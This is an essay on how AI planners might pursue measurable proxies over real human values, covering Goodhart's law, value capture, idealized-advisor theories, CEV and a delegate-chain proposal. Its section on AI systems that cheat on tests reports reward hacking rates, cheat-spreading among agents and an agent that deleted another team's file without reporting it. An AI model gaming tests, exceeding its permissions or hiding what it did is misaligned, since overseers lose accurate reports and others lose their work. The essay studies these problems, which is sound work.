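In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how a society could go wrong by pursuing what it can measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. It is harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because trial and error won't reveal the answer. Christiano makes the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising a person's reported life satisfaction and helping them live a good life. People already find the measurable goals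 easier to pursue, and he expects machine learning to widen the gap because it can search through so many strategies.

For a while, people notice when a measure fails and improve it. As the system grows more complex, they can no longer do this themselves, so they leave it to machines that also pursue measurable goals. Companies come to profit mainly from manipulation and theft, and police keep people feeling safe by hiding their own failures. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they do get richer for a time and thoughtful observers disagree about whether life is improving. A country that slows these changes falls behind the others.

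In the comments on his post, Christiano said he thought people would probably avoid catastrophe. But in the failures he had in mind, the results would still look fine to human raters, and the facts needed to see what was wrong would be too complicated for people to understand. Carl Shulman objected that such a halfway state would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose control almost entirely. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* also doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about.

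Shulman's objection seems right for failures people complain about, such as websites that manipulate them into clicking. It is less convincing when the measure is satisfaction, because satisfied people have little reason to undo anything.

An honest planner would prevent much of what Christiano describes. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and could fool its owners by tampering with the camera. They want to train such systems to report what they know, and note that tampering is a straightforward fact that people can understand. Reviewers could likewise ask an honest planner whether the police in a future world hide crimes. But if they ask whether that world's satisfied inhabitants live well, the planner could know every fact about those lives and still have no agreed standard for answering.

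### AI systems that cheat on tests

Nobody has tested Christiano's scenario on a whole society, but researchers have measured how often AI systems pursue a score at the expense of the task, which they call *reward hacking*. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

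Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case he describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

Cheating can greatly inflate a model's score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. On average they passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Strict instructions not to cheat greatly reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute tested five models and caught all of them cheating. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their behaviour wrong less than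 half the time. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

Cheating also spreads. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when they had no teammates' work to look at. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did.

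The low rates for some models suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating, which is a reason to doubt the more pessimistic parts of Christiano's story. But researchers could count instances of cheating only because they knew what an honest solution looked like, and reviewers of an unfamiliar world have no similar standard to compare it with.

### Why the highest score misleads

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Cheating is one reason, but the law can apply even when nobody cheats, because choosing the plan with the highest score favours plans whose scores overstate how good they are.

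Suppose a planner draws up 1,000 plans. Each has a true value $V$, which the reviewers can't see, and an indicator score

$$I = V + E$$

where $E$ is an error that has nothing to do with $V$. Both $V$ and $E$ follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error here isn't a bad forecast. The planner predicts the indicator perfectly, but the indicator is an imperfect guide to value.

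The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top score is therefore about $3.24\times\sqrt{2}\approx 4.6$. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any score is error:

$$E[V \mid I] = \frac{I}{2}$$

The expected true value of the chosen plan is about 2.3. The best plan available is worth about 3.2, but its expected score is only 3.2, so a plan with a larger positive error will usually outscore it.

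If the link between the indicator and true value breaks in unfamiliar worlds, the scores can look exactly the same while carrying no information about value:

| Plan | Expected score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring plan, if the indicator works | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Truly best plan, if the indicator works | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Highest-scoring plan, if the link is broken | 4.6 | 0 |

The reviewers would see 4.6 whether the indicator worked or not.

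While the link holds, searching more plans still helps. With a million plans, the top score rises to about 6.9 and that plan's expected true value to 3.4. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves more generally that expected true value rises without limit as the required score rises, if true value has no upper bound, errors are independent of it, and large errors are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution.

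A more realistic planner would propose some familiar plans and some strange ones, and the indicator would probably be less reliable for the strange ones. Suppose there are 500 of each, with the same average true value, but the errors for strange plans have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. The top familiar plan scores about 4.3 and has a true value of about 2.1. The top strange plan scores about 9.6 but has a true value of only about 1.0, because nine-tenths of its score is error. The strange plan will almost always rank first. Ranking plans by an indicator therefore leads reviewers to favour the outcomes it measures least reliably.

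A measure becomes a worse guide to the goal if extreme errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that Goodhart's law is very weak when the measure's errors follow a normal distribution. When they follow a power law, which makes huge errors much more likely, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal.

Errors may also depend on true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the two are independent and gives an example in which large errors tend to accompany low true values. In that example, choosing the highest score drives true value to its minimum. Reported satisfaction could behave like this. In a world where complaining is dangerous, the danger makes life bad and also makes the reports much too favourable.

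### What happens to everything the indicator omits

Besides making random errors, an indicator fails more predictably if it omits something that matters. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which a world has several valuable features and the indicator covers only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the features, so maximising the indicator pushes every unmeasured feature to its lowest possible level, because anything spent on that feature could have raised the score instead.

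In Neth's example, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ can't fall below 0, the true value is $x+y$, and resources allow only worlds where

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

A world that starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty has a value of 6. Maximising happiness alone leaves it with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so its value falls to about 4.25. But a world that starts with 2 units of each has a value of only 4, so the same policy improves it slightly.

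Neth therefore looks for a condition under which maximising the measure must leave the world worse than it is today. One sufficient condition is that some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today and every achievable world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. This sounds plausible for friendship. For private minds, which the shared-memory plan eliminates, reviewers would have to decide whether every achievable world without them is worse than the present. They turned to indicators because they couldn't answer questions like that.

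Neth considers using several measures, changing them over time, or stopping when things get worse. Several measures can still all miss something nobody knows how to measure. Stopping in time requires knowing whether true value is falling, which Neth points out is often hard to tell, partly because effects can be delayed.

### Would a satisfaction score mean the same thing?

Many surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best possible life. Each person bases their idea of the best possible life largely on the lives they know about. Someone who remembered thousands of lives from the inside would have a very different idea. If they answered 8, they might be living better than people who answer 8 today, because they had more good lives to compare theirs with, or worse, if remembering strangers' famines and bereavements had made an ordinary day seem wonderful.

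Survey researchers can look for this kind of shift by asking different groups to rate the same short description of a life. Suppose people today rate the life of a healthy teacher with two close friends a 6, and the planner predicts that people in the shared-memory world would rate it a 4. If people in that world are harsher raters, reviewers should adjust upwards the ratings those people give their own lives. But they may use the scale as people do today and think less of a life with only two close friends. Adjusting their ratings would then hide a real change in values. The planner could find out which explanation is right by predicting their answers to further questions, but reviewers would still have to decide whether to accept the new standard.

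The answers would also be less independent. A survey of 1,000 people is informative partly because they have mostly lived separate lives. If they all remember the same happy summer, their answers may provide much less evidence than 1,000 answers do now. And anyone who disliked sharing memories couldn't hide it from their neighbours, who might help them or press them to change their minds.

Other indicators have similar problems. The death rate depends on what counts as a death. Comparing incomes requires prices for goods that exist in both worlds, and some future goods, such as another person's childhood, have no price in today's markets.

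### When the measure becomes the goal

Reviewers might know all this at first but gradually forget it. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily targets. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided walking mattered more than art or friendship.

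He calls this *value capture*. It happens when someone with rich or still-developing values encounters a simplified version of them in their surroundings, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their circumstances. A person who uses a step count but regularly checks whether it makes them healthier hasn't been captured, because they would drop it if it didn't.

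Nguyen's main example comes from research on American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began ranking them, the schools had different missions, and students often chose between them by thinking about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterward, most students just tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Schools that served poor local communities fell in the rankings and lost donations, and most gave up their distinctive missions.

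Groups can be captured even without rewards. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, with a long report explaining how crude the index was. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to improve their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it.

Nguyen accepts that everyone gets their values from outside, but he thinks people live better when they adjust those values in response to experience. He was miserable when he tried to climb ever harder rocks, and happy once he looked for elegant climbs instead. His objection is that an official measure has to stay the same for everyone, so individuals can't adjust it in this way.

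Reviewers are especially vulnerable to value capture because it can also happen before a person has worked out what they value. Someone with no settled view about shared memory could look at the satisfaction forecast instead of spending months trying to form a view. The forecast also ranks all the plans, even where the reviewers' own preferences are incomplete, so it can hide the fact that they haven't decided. After a hundred such decisions, they may sincerely believe that a good world is one whose inhabitants report high satisfaction, and then they would have no reason to look for differences between goodness and reported satisfaction.

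### The case for using indicators anyway

Giving up indicators would also have drawbacks. Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who argues that numbers are easy to use in different settings because people need little shared background to understand them. England once measured land in *hides*, the amount needed to support a family. A hide of fertile land was smaller than a hide of poor land, so the unit measured what farmers cared about, but only local people could say how big one was. An official anywhere could check a measurement in acres.

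Indicators make reviewers accountable. If a panel publishes its indicators before it sees any plans, outsiders can check whether it followed them, and its members can't easily approve a plan just because they liked the presentation. Nobody can check a reviewer's private sense that a world seems good. A world that doesn't exist yet also has no local people who could take measurements.

Nguyen accepts that a precise common target can be worth its drawbacks for large shared projects such as vaccination. He sees much less benefit in everyone pursuing the same definition of good family life. The shared-memory plan would transform both health and families, so reviewers might rely on indicators to judge its effects on health but not its effects on families.

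Reviewers can also use indicators as minimum conditions. They reject every plan that falls below the minimum on any indicator and leave the rest unranked, instead of approving the plan with the highest score. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits, not maximising one of them.

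In Neth's example, if the planner must meet a floor of 3 units of happiness but needn't maximise happiness, there are enough resources left for up to 3.58 units of beauty. The total value can then reach 6.58, close to the best possible total of 6.64. But a world with 3 units of happiness and no beauty also meets the floor, so someone still has to care about beauty when choosing among the plans that remain.

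A floor also makes use of the fact that bad news can be more informative than good news. Suppose 95% of good worlds and 60% of bad ones would have mostly satisfied inhabitants. If a plan initially seems as likely to be good as bad, a forecast of satisfaction raises the chance that it is good to only

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.60}\approx 61\%$$

A forecast of widespread dissatisfaction lowers the probability that the outcome is desirable to $0.05/(0.05+0.40)\approx 11\%$. So reviewers have good reason to reject a world whose inhabitants would be dissatisfied, but much less reason to approve one because its inhabitants would be content.

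This advantage shrinks once a planner searches for plans that pass. If it can satisfy the inhabitants of bad worlds as easily as those of good ones, almost everything it proposes will pass, and the chance that a given plan is good stays near 50%. Setting floors for several different things, perhaps including how much power people keep over their own affairs, would make it harder for bad plans to pass, but it would also reject more good plans, particularly ones that replace a familiar good with something better.

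The shared-memory plan would probably meet minimum standards for hunger, violence, lifespan and reported satisfaction. Reviewers could add a minimum standard for mental privacy, which the plan would fail. But they would first have to decide that no amount of life or closeness could make up for losing private minds, a judgment they can't get from an indicator.

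## What an idealized version of the reviewer would approve

A reviewer still has to judge whether longer lives and greater closeness could make up for losing private minds. She may distrust her own answer, because she has never shared a memory and has had little time to think about the question. She could instead ask what she would say without those limitations. On this proposal, an outcome is good if she would approve it with full information, a vivid grasp of what the alternatives are like, and sound reasoning. Her *idealized self* is the person she would be under those conditions.

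An accurate planner could forecast the idealized reviewer's verdict if the actual reviewers could specify which idealized version they meant. Most objections concern whether they can specify this.

### From ideal advisors to the wishes of humanity

People often want things that are bad for them. Someone who mistakes a glass of bleach for water wants to drink it, but would not if she knew what it was. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the user crazy88 and a co-author trace the idea of idealizing desires back at least to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered defining a person's good as what they would desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to them.

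This needs correcting because a fully informed person has different needs. Someone going to the cinema should look up when the film starts, but her fully informed self already knows and doesn't want to look it up. In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by defining a person's good as what her idealized self would want her *actual* self to want. Philosophers call such accounts *ideal advisor theories*.

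Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to all of humanity. He wanted to give a superintelligent AI a goal without relying on its programmers to write a correct list of values. The AI would work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if we had developed further together.

*Extrapolated* means the system starts from people's present minds and predicts what they would want after these improvements. In Yudkowsky's simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew that, he would ask for box B. A harder case involves Fred's character. He has decided to murder Steve out of a hatred he hides from himself, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated wishes, because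 a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

*Coherent* means that the system acts only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a clear, strong preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Where humanity's wishes diverge, the system should leave options open. A commenter in the forum discussion *CEV* objects that agreement gets harder to find the further one extrapolates, and suggests finding the wishes people share first and extrapolating those. But people today share few wishes about exchanging memories.

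Yudkowsky also considers how far to trust an extrapolated self whom the present person couldn't understand. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's unimaginably distant selves would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could grasp. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecake they have. In his view, it should be easier for such selves to forbid something than to require it, although he was unsure whether to build this rule in from the start. The rule is sensible when the present is tolerable and changes are hard to reverse. It is less cautious than it looks when applied to the shared-memory plan, because people would die centuries earlier if the plan were vetoed.

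"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" considers a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who looks at the predicted result before the system acts and answers yes or no. The judge would be in almost the same position as the reviewers. They might be as shocked by the result as Benjamin Franklin would be by the present, and reject a good future for the wrong reasons. But if there were no judge, people would have to trust the system's extrapolation of what they would want without anyone looking at where it led.

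### When learning about a life changes the judge

A comment below crazy88's post explains the basic method. The AI system builds a model of how a person makes decisions, separates her values from her beliefs, and replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones. If $D$ is her way of deciding, $v$ her values and $b$ her beliefs, then

$$\text{actual choice}=D(v,\,b_{\text{person}}) \qquad\qquad \text{idealized choice}=D(v,\,b_{\text{AI}})$$

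This works well for the bleach, because learning what is in the glass leaves $v$ unchanged. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that it works in general. A robot built to make paperclips might have that goal written in one readable part of its program, but people's values are tangled up with their beliefs and habits, so an idealization has to decide what their values are as well as correct their factual beliefs.

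Experiencing a new way of life can also change $v$. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. One of his examples was a first kiss. Someone could have had many different first kisses, but after she has had one, she can't experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone.

The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a related problem, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review of her work. A person can compare liquorice and peach ice cream by tasting both, because eating them doesn't change her tastes. But she would need to be one kind of person to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and another kind to fully appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An advisor who could appreciate both lives would have to change so completely between them that she would have no stable personality from which to prefer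 one.

If the advisor lives the lives in sequence, their order matters because each life may affect how she experiences the next. Ten lives have $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible orders. Sobel therefore considered wiping her memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life is different from living it, and she would judge every life from the perspective of someone who remembers them all. The process might also drive her insane. Requiring her to stay sane might not help if anyone similar enough to the original person would go insane.

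This method would be an especially unfair test of the shared-memory plan. Its last step leaves the advisor remembering many lives from the inside, which is close to what the plan would do to everyone. She would therefore judge the plan after becoming much like the people living under it.

Sobel also objected that an idealized person's views would change over time, so it is unclear which of her opinions should count. Another of Sobel's objections was that the idealized person might see her ordinary self the way people see someone with severe brain damage, and conclude that it would be better off dead. An advisor used to sharing memories could feel much the same about life in a private mind.

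crazy88 and the co-author answer with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI system simulates many versions of the person, developed along different paths, and some of them vote and trade with one another. No member has to live every life, which avoids the amnesia, and voting combines their different views. The fear that they would rather see the ordinary person dead remains. Nor can any member compare all the lives, so each may misjudge the ones she hasn't lived.

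Someone also has to choose the members. Suppose 95% of the versions who had lived with shared memory would vote for the plan, but only 30% of those who hadn't. If $s$ is the share of seats held by members who had lived with it, the plan gets a majority when

$$0.95s+0.30(1-s)>0.5$$

which happens when $s$ is above about 31%. Whoever assigns the seats could decide the vote.

crazy88 and the co-author point out that Yudkowsky's proposal needs only to help an AI system find out roughly what people value, whereas a philosophical definition of a person's good must give the right answer in every case. Reviewers don't need a definition either. A rough method is enough when nearly every reasonable choice of members gives the same answer, but it isn't enough when the result depends on a few seats.

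### An advisor too different to speak for the reviewer

Even if one advisor could compare every life, the reviewer might have no reason to care what that advisor thinks. Norlin reports Rosati's example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy that she lacks to understand how much this hurts them, and may then want her to stop. But she may care no more about her advisor's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would care about the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with it.

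Norlin replies that Rosati's objections apply to an advisor who knows everything about her options, but not to one who knows only what the actual person is capable of knowing. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends full information by counting a person's ideals among her motivations, so an unsympathetic person who wishes she were kinder has a reason to listen to her kinder advisor. Both replies help, but an advisor limited to what a person with private memories can know might never learn what shared memory is like, and the reviewer may have no ideal that favours becoming someone who exchanges memories.

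Carlsmith shows how strange a fully informed advisor might be. He imagines an idealized version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something the ordinary Carlsmith can't understand. The galactic version calls it "kind of like happiness", but says it probably isn't conscious. Given a choice between creating that world and one of happy puppies playing in the grass, Carlsmith would be drawn to the puppies. The galactic version warns him that choosing them would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

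Carlsmith would agree with the warning if he went through the same process, but a process that turned him into a paperclip maker could also make him approve of paperclips. He asks what an ant would value if it were fully informed. We could describe a godlike mind that began as an ant, but it is hard to see why its opinions should count as the ant's. The reviewer is much closer to her idealized self than an ant is to a god, but perhaps not close enough for that self's approval of a world to count as hers when she can't see any good in it.

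### Why idealize at all?

The philosopher David Enoch thinks the proposal lacks a good reason for consulting idealized desires instead of actual ones. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) retells his comparison with a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, its reading would always be correct and a new battery would improve nothing. Similarly, it makes sense to improve a person's desires if those desires help her detect what is already good for her. But ideal advisor theories usually hold that her desires make things good for her. Enoch suspects that philosophers idealize desires to avoid the absurd answers that actual desires would give.

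Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture of an option isn't really a desire for that option as it is. To find someone's favourite ice cream, for example, testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, arrive equally hungry each time and taste the flavours in different orders. These steps help ensure that she is responding to the ice cream and not, say, to her toothpaste, and the testers can take them without knowing which flavour she ought to prefer. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig the theory to give convenient answers would be unlikely to choose an idealized self whose opinions are so hard to discover. Enoch continued to press the objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

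Sobel's reply is convincing as a reason to give the advisor accurate information. It doesn't explain why she should also be kinder or more consistent, as she might be if she became the person she wishes she were. It also works best when one experience doesn't affect how she judges the next, and living among shared minds may change her judgment in ways she can't undo. In 2009 Sobel still thought that informed desires give the most plausible account of well-being, though in 1994 he had called the full-information version of that account unworkable.

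### Carlsmith's three problems

Carlsmith accepts that people can learn from their idealized selves but doubts that these selves can set an authoritative standard. His reasons are indeterminacy, circularity and passivity.

*Indeterminacy* means that reasonable ways of idealizing the same person may give different answers. Suppose a novel with no false statements or errors of logic turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call this brainwashing before reading the novel and an insight afterwards. Requiring "full information" doesn't settle whether her idealized self should read it.

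The reviewer could choose the idealization procedure herself, but her present choice might be a mistake. Letting her idealized self choose is circular, because she would first have to decide which idealized self to ask. Requiring each idealized self to endorse the process that produced her doesn't solve this, since thorough brainwashing could make her approve of having been brainwashed. Adding more checks has no natural stopping point, because if ten copies of the reviewer think for a thousand years, one can always ask what a hundred copies would conclude after a million years.

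*Passivity* is the habit of always looking to another self for the answer. Suppose the right choice is whatever a person would choose with full information. Once she has that information, asking what she would choose can't help her, because she still has to make up her mind. Carlsmith concludes that some choices create a person's values instead of discovering them. Even if all her idealized selves agreed, she could reject their advice. A friend of his worried that his own idealized self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, and Carlsmith's answer is that the friend needn't accept Voldemort's values.

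The view that people create a standard by choosing it is attractive when it concerns one person's life, but more troubling for a panel, because the reviewers would be creating a standard for billions of other people.

Carlsmith also gives a reason not to abandon idealization. A person's idealized selves may disagree about a lot and still nearly all agree that torturing cats would be a mistake. Their agreement could help reviewers reject clearly bad plans, even if it can't help them rank strange ones.

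### Two advisors on the shared-memory plan

Imagine two idealized versions of one reviewer. Both know every fact about the shared-memory plan, have read its future inhabitants' testimony and have thought about it for a century. Only one of them has also lived in the shared-memory world. The planner might predict these answers:

| Idealized self | Verdict on the plan | Procedure she recommends |
|---|---|---|
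| Keeps a private mind throughout | Reject | Learn about the world without living in it |
| Also lives in the shared-memory world | Approve | Live in the world before judging it |

The two advisors can criticise each other. The one with a private mind doesn't know vividly what one of the alternatives is like, while the other has let the plan change the values she uses to judge it. Each endorses the procedure that made her, so the reviewer can't tell from the planner's perfect forecasts which advisor to follow.

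Each of the reviewer's idealized selves might also prefer the other's life. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a similar case, in which someone will prefer being unmarried if they marry and prefer being married if they don't. Following either self's preference would then lead to a life that the self living it wanted to leave.

The planner could help the reviewer check how living in the new world had persuaded her. Carlsmith discusses the idea that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. The reviewer could ask whether she would also come to approve a deliberately bad version of the world, in which a government edits the memories people exchange. If ten years there would leave her just as enthusiastic, her approval of the proposed version would be weak evidence that it is desirable. Her approval would be stronger evidence if she would condemn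 the bad version. The test isn't conclusive because, as Carlsmith notes, people grow attached to whatever hometown and family they happen to have, and few would call that a distortion.

Reviewers can still use the points where the advisors agree, much as someone with incomplete preferences can accept an option that every reasonable weighting favours. For example, both advisors might approve of living for centuries if people's minds stayed private. The reviewers could then ask the planner whether it can carry out the medical part of its plan without the exchange of memories.

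In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They count Yudkowsky's proposal as a forerunner but don't assume that flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. They aim instead for a changing collection of goals pursued by many different people, and they want users and communities to keep the power to decide what an AI system should help them become.

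This fits AI systems that advise many people separately, since one person's assistant can encourage solitude while another's encourages company. The shared-memory plan is harder to adopt in some communities but not others, because people in a community that kept private minds would still have friends and relatives elsewhere, whose memories of them would circulate among strangers. That community would need the others to agree to limits on what they shared.

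## Delegating the judgment to future or simulated selves

Different ways of idealizing a reviewer can give different verdicts, so anyone relying on an idealized reviewer has to specify the process exactly. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) specifies such a process for a single simulated person. *Indirect normativity* is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI system a process for working out what is good, instead of a list of good things.

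### A simulated person with unlimited time

Christiano's process begins with a computer simulation of a human mind. The simulated person lives in a virtual environment with enormous computing power and can think about what matters for as long as they like. Whatever they finally conclude becomes the AI system's goal. *Indirect decision theory* gives a compact version of the idea, in which the value of a world $w$ is

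$$U(w)=\text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be after an idealized process of reflection}$$

and the system takes the action with the highest expected $U$.

Yudkowsky had described humanity's extrapolated wishes in ordinary language, but Christiano wanted a definition precise enough to write as a program. He said his was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

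No computer could run the program, so an AI system would have to reason about its result, much as a mathematician can know whether a huge number is even without writing it out. Christiano hoped this would work because people can already say something about what the simulated person would conclude, and a system as clever as people could do the same. He later doubted it, because a system might be good enough at science and business to gain a lot of power and still be unable to work out what someone would think after a million years in a virtual library.

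An accurate planner can predict the simulated person's answer, but Christiano also worried that the answer itself might be bad, because the person would be very unlike anyone who has ever lived. Reviewers of the shared-memory plan want to know whether it would be good for families and friendships, and someone who has spent a million years inside a simulation may be a poor judge of either.

### A chain of delegates

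In 2021, Christiano and colleagues sketched a replacement at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Christiano now heads. It relies on people living fairly normal lives, each of whom makes only a small judgment. A *delegate* is a possible future person to whom a present reviewer hands over a judgment. In the simplest version, where nothing happens by chance, the method works like this:

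1. The planner considers many possible worlds, most of which contain people the reviewer could delegate to. She asks it what would happen to these people over the next 24 hours and picks the one whose decisions she would trust most. Usually this is some version of herself tomorrow.
2. The planner predicts whom that delegate would pick from the same possible worlds, then whom the next delegate would pick, and so on for a long time.
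3. The planner predicts how much the last delegate would like each action that is available today, and chooses the action she likes best.

If $T_{H}(H')$ is how much a person $H$ would trust another person $H'$ to decide, the chain is

$$H_{t+1}=\arg\max_{H'}\,T_{H_t}(H')$$

and the opinion of the last delegate, $H_n$, ranks today's actions. The planner works out the whole chain before it acts, so most of the delegates never have to exist.

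Suppose the planner is deciding whether to lock a door. The reviewer compares herself tomorrow if it locks the door with herself tomorrow if it doesn't. In the second case she misses a meal, so she picks the first. She has looked at what happened to two people very like herself and decided which of them she would rather leave in charge, without trying to work out how either choice will affect the next century.

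She can also take longer before delegating, or pick somebody else if she is about to die or knows someone wiser, and she can even pick a machine. If the comparison is difficult, two AI systems can debate it in front of her. Christiano and colleagues note that picking one favourite out of a huge number of possible people may be risky, because the person who looks most trustworthy may be unusually likely to choose badly. This is the same problem as with the highest-scoring plan, and they suggest spreading the choice over many delegates.

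The advantage of this arrangement is that nobody has to judge a world far outside their experience. Today's reviewer only needs to know whether tomorrow's reviewer will be fed, safe and thinking clearly. She doesn't need an opinion about shared memory, because the last delegate will judge that after getting used to it day by day.

### What the chain takes for granted

The proposal assumes that an AI system can fairly easily keep people safe and reasonably happy while it gathers resources and keeps their options open. It also assumes that people will accept a long period in which AI systems do only what present moral standards treat as basic, and otherwise wait for future people to decide what they want. The proposal also requires the people involved to be basically reasonable, and the system to answer honestly when they ask about the futures it predicts.

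The system needs to know little about the distant delegates. It can predict that they will be unhappy if they have lost all their power, without having to predict their moral philosophy. So it protects them and gains influence on their behalf, and they decide later how to use that influence.

So the method is mainly a way of postponing hard decisions. Reviewers who used it on the shared-memory plan would probably end up starting on the medicine and leaving memory exchange to people who know more. That seems sensible, but it works only if the decision can wait. If the plan can only be adopted as a whole, or another country is about to adopt it, the reviewers need the last delegate's opinion now.

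Small errors could also accumulate. Suppose each daily handover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong in a way that no later delegate corrects. Over sixty years there are about 21,900 handovers, so the chance that none of them goes wrong is

$$0.9999^{21{,}900}\approx 11\%$$

With a 1 in 100,000 chance, it is about 80%. Nobody knows the real figure, or how often later delegates would notice and repair a mistake.

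Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already run it. Everyone makes choices that affect who they will become, and hopes the result is good. The comparison seems fair if the planner uses the chain to choose its next step and works out a new chain the following day. It is less fair if the planner uses one predicted chain to approve a sixty-year programme, because a mistake that would otherwise not have been made for decades can then determine today's decision.

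### The paperclip advertisement

Someone can also deliberately lead a chain of reasonable delegates astray. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible and shows a person a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement. Nothing looks wrong on any day over the next five years, so each delegate approves the next, but at the end of that time the person decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends their time making them.

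ARC's research on honest answers may not be enough to make the planner warn people about manipulation, because it covers only questions that people can understand and that have clear answers. If tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when asked for a random number, the system may call this chance, because people have no better explanation. The way an advertisement gradually changes someone's values might be equally beyond human understanding.

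The proposed answer assumes that such manipulation is rare unless somebody selects for it. Before seeing any advertisement, the reviewer doesn't care which of a thousand she sees, and she would be equally willing to delegate to any of the thousand people she might become. Nearly all of them think a world devoted to paperclips would be bad. The planner can therefore average their opinions without needing to understand how the manipulative advertisement worked.

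The kind of average matters. Suppose 999 of these selves rate the paperclip world −1 and the convert rates it $L$. The average is

$$\frac{L-999}{1000}$$

which is positive if $L$ is above 999. A sufficiently ecstatic convert would therefore outvote everyone else, like the delighted later self in Pettigrew's method, unless each self had only one vote.

The planner must also consider what else the marketer could have done, which is harder than listing its own options. Christiano and colleagues aren't sure an AI system could answer such questions, even if they got it to report honestly what it knows.

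### The altered atmosphere

Averaging the delegates' opinions gives the wrong answer when the conditions for good reasoning are rare. Suppose people reason well only in air much like the Earth's, and in any other mixture lose their judgment too slowly for observers to see what has gone wrong. If the planner considers a thousand atmospheres and people stay sane in ten of them, the average mostly reflects the opinions of people who have lost their judgment. The sane delegates are then the outliers, as the convert was before, and the planner can't tell the two cases apart by counting opinions.

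Christiano and colleagues would therefore treat the average as a presumption that good reasons can override. One such reason is that a situation closely resembles the conditions people are adapted to, so the planner can prefer familiar air without knowing why strange air is harmful. Christiano and colleagues don't count what would have happened by default as such a reason, since a manipulator may have arranged it.

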